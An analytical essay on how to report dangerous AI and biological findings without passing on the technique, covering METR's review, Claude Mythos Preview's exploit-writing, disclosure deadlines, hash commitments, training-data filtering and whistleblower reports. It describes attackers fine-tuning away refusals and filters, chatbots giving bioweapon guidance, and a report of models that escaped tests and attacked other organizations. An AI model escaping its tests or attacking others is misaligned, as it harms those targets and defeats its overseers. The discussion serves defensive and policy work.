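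METR's safeguard was the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information, as stated in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the larger study published alongside the review, METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

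How much to rely on METR depends partly on its independence. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for some of its own research. It also needs their cooperation for future reviews. Still, it disagreed with Anthropic in public, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted only to please the company. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed a warning threshold in the company's policy.

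Even so, METR is one organization, and its researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the redacted evidence. A second team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. IBBIS can give the same files to any number of qualified scientists, including ones who dislike each other's work, whereas Anthropic decides which evaluators get access.

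## Is the separation harder for an AI model than for a virus?

Withholding a technique protects people only if the technique is what an attacker lacks. Someone who reads how to make an airborne virus still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill to make it. An AI model already has much of the ability, so a person who can use the model may not need anyone else's method.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a clear example. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that, when a user asked, the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits (working attacks) for them. The researchers simply gave the model the software and a one-paragraph request in ordinary language. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training made such requests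 overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Keeping the prompt secret would have protected very little, so Anthropic withheld the model.

This contrast with a virus is strongest for computer crime, where the model can do the whole job. In biology, a model mostly gives its user text, and somebody still has to do the laboratory work. A biological claim is also harder to prove. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that an end-to-end test in biology would mean having someone build a weapon.

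### Who can get the model?

What an attacker gains from the bare claim depends mainly on whether he can use the model.

| Who can use the model | What the claim gives an attacker | What he still lacks | What is worth withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer and chosen partners | Proof that a model can do this | The model | The model, and how the developer trained it |
| Anyone with an account, behind safeguards | A reason to try this model | A way past the safeguards | Ways past the safeguards |
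| Anyone, as a download | The name of a tool he can have today | Some skill in using or retraining it | Very little |

If the model is unreleased, the claim can raise an attacker's estimate of his chances, but it doesn't make an attempt any easier. He still has to steal the model or wait for a similar one. The claim may be more useful to a rival developer. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival therefore learns that ordinary progress is enough to produce them, though it was presumably pursuing that progress already.

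When the public can use a model through a guarded service, an attacker can learn from the claim that getting past the safeguards is worth his time. The testers' elicitation methods may show him how, so they are often the part to withhold. But unlike a journal, the developer keeps some control after the report comes out. It can watch for suspicious accounts and block ways around the safeguards as it learns of them. In September 2026, Anthropic's Fable model passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model that the company considered safer.

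A developer can also give fuller access to people it has vetted. In October 2026 Anthropic set up three tiers for security professionals, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The tier with the fewest restrictions is for organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic and the US government vet its members together. Unlike the scheme planned for the H5N1 details, this one controls access to the dangerous object itself, the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw access later, which isn't possible with a list of mutations that scientists have already read.

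A downloadable model is the worst case for redaction, because the developer can't recall the copies. Attackers can delete any separate program that blocks dangerous requests. They can also undo the model's training to refuse by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as often cheap. A report that names such a model and its dangerous ability therefore comes close to giving readers that ability, even with every prompt removed. The report is most useful before the release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the model.

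Separating the finding from the method is harder for a model that people can download than for a virus. It may be easier for a model that stays on the developer's computers, because the public can read the claim and even some of the prompts without gaining the dangerous ability.

### Fix it, then describe it

Security researchers publish dangerous details through a routine called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers and gives them a deadline. She publishes the details when they release a fix, called a *patch*, or when the deadline passes. This gives the maintainers time to protect their users, but they can't bury the report by ignoring it. She may withhold the full technical details a little longer so that users can install the patch.

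In November 2026, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, both announced shorter deadlines.

| What the deadline covers | Late 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days, if reported from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic: other flaws | 90 days | 45 days, if reported from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic: flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
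| Anthropic: wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero: all flaws | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions, such as 14 more days for a maintainer who is making progress. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic said the old deadlines were based on the assumption that two parties would rarely find the same flaw. Now, if one AI model can find a flaw, someone else running another model is increasingly likely to find it too.

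Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a flaw themselves. Over a three-month deadline, their chance is about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). If AI raises the monthly chance to 30 percent, the three-month chance is about 66 percent, and a one-month deadline reduces it to 30 percent. But if the maintainers can't write a patch in a month, publication gives the flaw to every attacker at once. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

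A patch also gives attackers a strong hint about a flaw that remains in any copy not yet updated, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Given the public reference to a flaw and its patch, Mythos Preview could write a working exploit unaided. Carlini and colleagues note that this used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

No such routine would have worked for the H5N1 papers, because a 90-day delay would have changed almost nothing. Nobody could have issued a patch for human immune systems. To close the weakness, scientists would have had to develop a vaccine and governments would have had to give it to billions of people.

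Still, the dividing line depends partly on whether somebody controls the weak point and can fix it for most users, not only on whether the finding concerns biology or computers. Suppliers could fix the DNA-screening software that Wittmann and his co-authors had tested, and OpenAI could fix GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals. If OpenAI had already released that model as a download, people could have kept using the faulty version.

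A fault in one developer's model may also exist in other developers' models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that developers tell each other about significant risks and remedies in a similar way. A small number of AI companies can do this more easily than the padlock hobbyist could.

### Fingerprints of flaws that nobody could see yet

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found. Carlini and colleagues described a few of the patched flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They discussed other flaws without naming the software, and admitted that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

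Carlini and colleagues partly made up for this with *cryptographic hashes*. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from its fingerprint, or make a different file with the same fingerprint. They published fingerprints of the reports and exploits they were keeping secret, and promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Once a file is released, readers can compute its fingerprint and check that it matches the one published in April.

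The published fingerprint proves that Anthropic already had the file in April, but not that the file describes a real flaw. Carlini and colleagues point out that the file could even be empty. A bluff would be embarrassing when the file was due to be released, so the promise to release it is some evidence of sincerity, but readers can't judge the contents until then.

The method also hides a file only if its contents are hard to guess. If a file contained only the name of one of a thousand programs, an attacker could compute all thousand fingerprints and look for the match. Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of fingerprints, and the files behind it have room for a full description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). An attacker couldn't practically guess all of that exactly.

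A dishonest company could publish fingerprints of many findings and reveal only the ones that made it look good. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a fingerprint from the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. It also reveals each finding in steps. At first, readers see only the fingerprint and its date. Once Anthropic has told the software's maintainers, readers can also see how severe the flaw is. They learn which software it affects only when the disclosure period ends.

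By 2 November 2026 the ledger held 7,349 fingerprints. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Outside security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 percent of them, but Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws. This is good evidence that the claims in April weren't a bluff, since overworked volunteers have little reason to fix flaws that don't exist.

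The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model independently at the time and found that, when directed to, it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* repeats these results, which describe what the model achieved without explaining how to reproduce it.

But only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch. VulnCheck, a security company, complained in June that ten findings were still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. By November Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had passed the deadline. The extra time may protect users, but it also means outsiders must wait longer to check the undisclosed findings.

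### Published methods as training data

In 2012, only people could learn from a methods section. Language models are now trained on text that includes scientific writing, and they can explain a published method to someone who would never have found or understood the original paper.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can prevent this by removing such text before training. The researchers trained several models of the same design from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers flagged every document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8 percent of the main training set. The strictest filter removed all of these documents. A milder one used a second program to let some harmless documents back in during the last phase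 of training. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed.

The researchers then tested the models with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. One question asks which mutations appeared when H5N1 became airborne in a mammal, the kind of detail the NSABB had wanted the journals to leave out. Anyone who always picked the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test would get 46 percent, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering didn't seem to harm the models' general knowledge.

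Next, the researchers acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models from which the researchers had tried to remove the knowledge after training. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The filtering is impressive compared with other safeguards, but it wouldn't do much to stop a skilled attacker. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo it for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues think the text might be the expensive part. The test questions and accompanying documents they used had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble.

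Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using what someone shows it. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes such text helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. All the models were small and less capable than others of their size, and the researchers tested only their factual knowledge of dangerous biology.

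Later studies had mixed results. Maiwald and colleagues filtered virus proteins out of the training data for specialized biology models, which developers usually release for download. The models became worse at predicting the properties of virus proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing data restored their performance for at most about $80. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by suppressing medical knowledge during training. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore it as after filtering alone. Medical knowledge was a stand-in here too, so it is uncertain how well this would work for dangerous techniques.

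These results make redacting a paper more valuable than it was in 2012. Once a method is public, each developer has to filter it out, and an attacker can still find the paper and show it to the model or use it for fine-tuning. An attacker can't use the paper this way if the method was left out of it. O'Brien and colleagues followed the same reasoning with their own data. They released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out. Those documents would have saved an attacker some of the work of assembling training text.

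Redaction could also become easier to defeat. In 2012, the WHO group heard that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing from the H5N1 papers, and a capable enough model might eventually do this for people who aren't scientists. *Deep Ignorance* used small models, so we can't judge from its results how close that is.

### What a few months are worth

A developer that withholds a dangerous model can't stop others from building one. O'Brien and colleagues, drawing on research from 2024, estimate that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. Maiwald and colleagues, writing in October 2026, expect downloadable models to spread dangerous abilities a few months after the leading models come out. Rival laboratories can also reproduce a virus, and two groups had made airborne H5 viruses at almost the same time. But AI companies are all trying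 to build more capable models, so one of them may reach the same dangerous ability without looking for it.

The delay is useful if defenders can act during it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) gave Mythos Preview to organizations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. CNA reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. A delay of a few months would help much less against a new virus.

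### When does publication help defenders more?

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because the company feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, including that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the real model. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought these critics were borrowing conclusions from a field with unusually good defences. Maintainers can often patch software within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

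Other fields don't have this advantage. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone protect people from a nuclear bomb.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". It helps defenders who didn't already know about the danger, if a good solution exists and they can afford to apply it widely. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. AI misuse often exploits social habits, such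 as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which can't be patched the way software can.

Their emphasis on whether a solution exists is still useful, because it distinguishes OpenAI's repaired model from H5N1. Their description of computer security is less accurate now. Maintainers receive more reports than they can handle, and attackers with a capable model can turn a new patch into an exploit before most people install the patch. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run but accept that attackers could have the advantage first.

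AI models also change who is in the Goldilocks zone. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic engineers who had no security training could produce exploits. Such models let more people use technical knowledge, but they also let more people do without a publication, because the model finds the flaw for them. Published details matter less to an attacker who has a model like this and more to one whose weaker model can only follow instructions. In laboratory biology, Hong's trial of mid-2025 models showed little sign of such a change.

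Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead what they would want the whole field to do. If every group assumes that the others will publish, nobody holds anything back. But a single company can't decide for the field. If a rival is certain to publish next week, withholding the finding protects people for a week at most, and defenders lose a week they could have used to prepare.

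Their rule lets people take into account attackers who will discover the knowledge themselves, but as a separate consideration. Anthropic's shorter deadlines rest on that consideration, because if attackers are likely to find a flaw within three months and maintainers can fix it in one, it isn't worth keeping the flaw secret for three. For a dangerous biological method with no fix in sight, faster rediscovery weakens the case for secrecy but doesn't make publication safer.

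## How could an employee report a dangerous capability without passing on the technique?

A developer decides which of its test results the public sees. An employee who thinks the company has ignored a dangerous result, or described it wrongly, may want to tell a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist. She may well have access to the score, the prompts and the model's answers. Sending everything may put weapons instructions in an inbox that someone could break into, but the recipient can do very little with only a general worry.

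The employee's claim is often easier to check than a virologist's. Fouchier and Kawaoka had to convince readers that a virus could spread through the air. She may only have to show that the company's records differ from what it published, or that a score crossed a threshold and nobody acted, and an official can check either without knowing any biology.

### Four questions about each item

Before she puts anything into her draft, she can ask:

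1. Does the recipient need it to believe the claim?
2. Does the recipient need it to act on the claim?
3. Would it help an attacker?
4. Can the recipient obtain it directly from the company?

The employee should include any item that is useful to the recipient and nearly harmless, even if the company could supply it, because an official has to know what to ask for. If an item is hazardous but the recipient can get it from the company, she can say where it is and who has seen it instead of including it. If it is hazardous and the recipient has no use for it, she should leave it out.

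If the recipient needs a hazardous item and has no way to get it, the employee should look for a different recipient. An official who can demand documents, or an evaluator with employee-level access, like METR's team at Anthropic, can open records that a journalist can't.

### An invented case

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tests a model called Heron on questions about planning laboratory work. Heron scores 71 percent, while biologists with doctorates averaged 48 percent. The company's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 60 percent. A month later the company releases Heron with its ordinary safeguards and publishes a score of 55 percent from an earlier run. The engineer decides to write to a state official who has the power to demand company records.

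| What she knows | Needed to believe? | Needed to act? | Helps an attacker? | Available from the company? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test's name and date | Yes | Yes, to find the record | No, unless the name gives something away | Yes | State |
| The score | Yes | Yes | A little | Yes | State |
| The human baseline | Yes, to judge the score | No | No | Yes | State |
| The company's threshold | Yes | Yes, to see which rule applies | No | Yes | State |
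| Transcripts of the answers | Only to check the grading | Later, by a specialist | Yes | Yes | Point to |
| The prompts | Only to repeat the test | Later, by a specialist | Yes | Yes | Point to |
| The model files | No | No | Yes, because they are the dangerous object | Testers can use the model without a copy | Leave behind |
| Names of those who decided | Yes, as witnesses | Yes, to know whom to ask | A little, as targets for fraud | Perhaps not | State |

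The score could still do some harm, because Heron is already on sale and an attacker would learn which product is worth trying, so she has good reason to write to the official in confidence before telling anyone else. She should also leave out the location of the model files, since a thief could use it and the version number is enough to identify the model. If the test were named after a pathogen and the trait it was meant to gain, she could give the record number instead.

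Her report could be as short as this:

> On 3 March I ran the Laboratory Planning Test on Heron, version 12. The model scored 71 percent, while biologists with doctorates averaged 48 percent. Under our published policy, a score above 60 percent requires stronger safeguards. In its model report of 2 April, the company gave the score as 55 percent, below the threshold. That figure comes from a run on 10 February with one attempt per question instead of five. The company didn't mention the March run, and I don't know why. The prompts, answers and grades for both runs are in evaluation record 417 in the company's testing archive. Lena Ortiz graded both runs. Ines Calder, head of biological testing, and Tom Reyes, who approved the release, discussed the March score with me on 12 March, and there are minutes of that discussion. I haven't attached any prompts or answers, because they could help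 someone make a weapon. Please ask the company to preserve record 417 before you contact anyone named here.

The official can compare the published policy with the published score, and then ask for one record. The company might fairly reply that its threshold applies to single attempts, and that taking the best of five exaggerates what a beginner could do. The official can raise this himself because the engineer included the number of attempts. She also hasn't guessed at anyone's motive, so her report will still be accurate if the omission turns out to be a mistake.

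If she later spoke to a journalist, she could leave out the record number and replace the names with job titles. The journalist couldn't open the record, and publishing its number would mainly help someone trying to steal the record.

### Why a pointer can replace a copy

The official can't tell from a pasted transcript whether the engineer shortened it, mixed up two runs or invented it, so he would want the original file anyway. The company's archive may also show who created that file, when, and whether anyone has changed it since.

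Citing a specific record is also risky for an employee who is lying. If record 417 doesn't exist, or shows a score of 55 percent for 3 March, the official will know within a day that her claim is false. The official can also check it with the three witnesses. Ortiz is probably the most useful, because she saw the answers but had no part in the decision to release the model. Calder and Reyes may have reasons to play the result down, although the minutes limit how far they can.

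Each copy is also another place the technique can leak from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transcript passes through the computers of the engineer, her lawyer, the official, a scientific adviser and a journalist, and that an intruder has a 2 percent chance of stealing it from each computer. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. If the engineer sends a pointer instead, the transcript stays where it already was.

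### What a 2024 proposal would have included

A June 2024 proposal would adapt coordinated vulnerability disclosure to dangerous AI capabilities. Its authors interviewed 66 experts and recommended that the US Congress create an office to receive reports from developers, evaluators and independent researchers. The office would pass serious reports to whoever could respond, such as a health agency or the companies that make synthetic DNA, before the public heard about them. The authors also listed what a report should include and what it should leave out.

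| Content | The 2024 proposal | The engineer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model version | Include | Stated |
| Test results | Include every dangerous capability evaluation | Two runs of one test |
| Safeguards and plans for responding to incidents | Include | Only the rule that requires stronger safeguards |
| Computing power used in training, and where | Include | Left out |
| An indication of how sensitive the report is | Include | Only a note on what she withheld |
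| Model design, training data, and training and fine-tuning methods | Leave out | Left out |
| Prompts and the model's answers | On neither list | Pointed to |
| Witnesses and the location of records | Only the parties involved in testing | Stated |

Most of the differences arise because the proposal's lists are for a developer or evaluator describing a whole model, while the engineer is reporting one discrepancy. The sensitivity label would be useful in her letter, because a clerk who opens it needs to know not to forward it.

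The proposal has a more serious gap in how it treats prompts and answers. It excludes the model's design and training methods because these are commercially sensitive and a malicious group might steal them to build a rival system. But the list of exclusions doesn't mention weapon instructions that the model may have written, so someone who followed both lists literally could attach a complete transcript as part of the test results. An employee who relies on these lists therefore still needs the third question.

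The paper recommends exempting trade secrets in the reports from freedom-of-information requests. Such requests might also have exposed the H5N1 details if a government had kept them on file. An exemption for trade secrets may not cover a model's answer about weapons, which is another reason to leave that answer out of the report. The paper also warns that people who find a dangerous capability and have no channel they trust may go public too early and alert malicious actors to it.

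### What the public learned about GPT-5

The Wall Street Journal published an investigation on 25 July 2026 based partly on employees' accounts, as CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) and other outlets reported. *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) lists the newspaper's sources as current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons.

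The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes the main claims. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons, and some received step-by-step guides that employees said high school biology students could follow. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers.

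Readers can check the high rating because OpenAI announced it at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, dated 7 August 2025, treats the version of the model that reasons before answering as "High" in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and had chosen the rating as a precaution, mainly to prepare for later updates. The initial rating was therefore weaker evidence of danger than the words "high-risk" suggest.

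The employees added an important claim, that OpenAI later lowered the rating, but the card doesn't confirm it. When OpenAI added a section to the card in April 2026, it left the High rating in place. The employees could still be right, because the card may record only the decision at launch, or the change may have applied to another version. To settle this, a reader would need facts that are almost useless to an attacker: the date of the change, the version affected, the old and new levels, and the reason.

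The evidence that ChatGPT's answers were dangerous is also indirect. Pearl quotes the Journal's statement that experts in biology and terrorism reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate". The newspaper attributed this to people familiar with the matter, so unnamed sources were relaying the opinion of unnamed experts. A named specialist who had read the chats could have made that judgement much more convincing by confirming it, without the newspaper publishing any of the chats.

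OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. OpenAI had suspended the accounts but hadn't notified the authorities. It said it refers queries to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger. Pearl reports no answer from OpenAI about the lowered rating.

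Pearl, The Decoder and Business Today all describe the investigation without naming a pathogen or quoting any prompt or instructions, and readers can still understand the complaint. But Pearl notes that the Journal didn't fully explain how OpenAI had detected the queries, and none of the three gives the number of users who received usable answers. Without that number, later summaries can easily give conflicting impressions. Business Today writes that OpenAI's safety systems blocked most of the requests. CybersecAsia writes that hundreds of users asked and that the chatbot provided "detailed, workable answers", which sounds as if most of them got what they wanted.

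Journalists can also read the hazardous material and keep it out of their stories. For a New York Times story in April 2026, scientists shared transcripts of chatbots explaining how to make and use biological weapons. One of the scientists, David Relman, had advised the journal on the botulinum papers. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release, and the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre, according to The Star's reprint of the story, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Kevin Esvelt shared some of his conversations but considered others too dangerous, Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*.

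This is better evidence than anonymous testimony, because named scientists vouched for it and reporters saw some of the text. But the story described what several of the chats were about, so it limited the idea hazard less than the data hazard. An employee who shows transcripts to a newspaper loses control over which topics it publishes.

### Is such a report too easy to dismiss?

If a report omits transcripts, the company can say that the employee has offered no proof, and some recipients will accept that. But recipients may ignore a warning even when they have full access to the evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two OpenAI employees who e-mailed top executives months before the company's models escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. The executives ignored them. They had told the employees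 that the tests needed to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time.

Those executives could have inspected any system the employees mentioned, so a lack of attachments was probably not the problem. A recipient who didn't have to meet the release date might have responded differently.

The objection is stronger outside the company, and the best reply is to be specific. A company can answer "The company is hiding how dangerous Heron is" with a general denial, but "Heron scored 71 percent on 3 March" is either true or false. A company that falsely denies the score to an official takes a legal risk, for example under California's SB 53.

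A journalist can ask the same question but can't make anyone answer it. She may reasonably decide not to publish until a second person confirms the score. If she does, the engineer would do better to help her find that person, or to go to an official, than to send her the transcripts.

### What if someone deletes the records?

The engineer asks the official to have the record preserved before he contacts anyone she names, because her pointer is useless if the record is gone when he looks for it. The legal duty to keep documents may not be enough. California's five-year rule covers the full text of documents that a developer published with redactions, which doesn't necessarily include raw test results.

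She could also compute a cryptographic hash of the finished record on the company's system and include the hash in her report, as Anthropic did for software flaws it hadn't disclosed. Checking the record against the hash would show whether anyone had altered it since, though the hash couldn't restore a deleted file.

If she has good reason to expect someone will destroy the evidence, she might want to keep the harmless parts, such as the score sheet and the e-mails about the decision. She should ask a lawyer whether her contract and the law allow it. The official can separately order the company to give a sealed copy of the transcripts to a government laboratory that is equipped to store them.

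Losing the transcripts would also do less damage than losing the only sample of a virus, because an evaluator can run the test again as long as the model and the questions exist. If the best prompts were lost too, the new score might be lower, so a lower score wouldn't prove the engineer wrong.

### Mistakes about what is hazardous

An engineer may know a lot about testing models but very little about viruses. She could mention the step where the model's plan kept failing because she thinks it is reassuring, even though it is the kind of practical detail that Lewis and colleagues warned about. She could also leave out the score, which is the fact the official most needs, because it came from a biological weapons test.

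Two rules would prevent many of these errors. The first is never to include text that the model wrote in answer to a hazardous question, or the prompts that produced it, however harmless an extract looks. The second is to point to any material the employee is unsure about rather than include it, since she can supply it later but can't take it back. A biosecurity specialist could also check the draft without seeing the transcripts.

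An employee can also misjudge the danger. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 card that all the models it compared beat the median expert score of 22.1 percent on 350 questions about virology experiments. But on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, they all scored below the expert median of 42 percent. An employee who reported only the virology result would have been accurate but misleading. If the engineer knows of a test on which Heron did badly, she should add a sentence about it, because the company will mention it in its reply.
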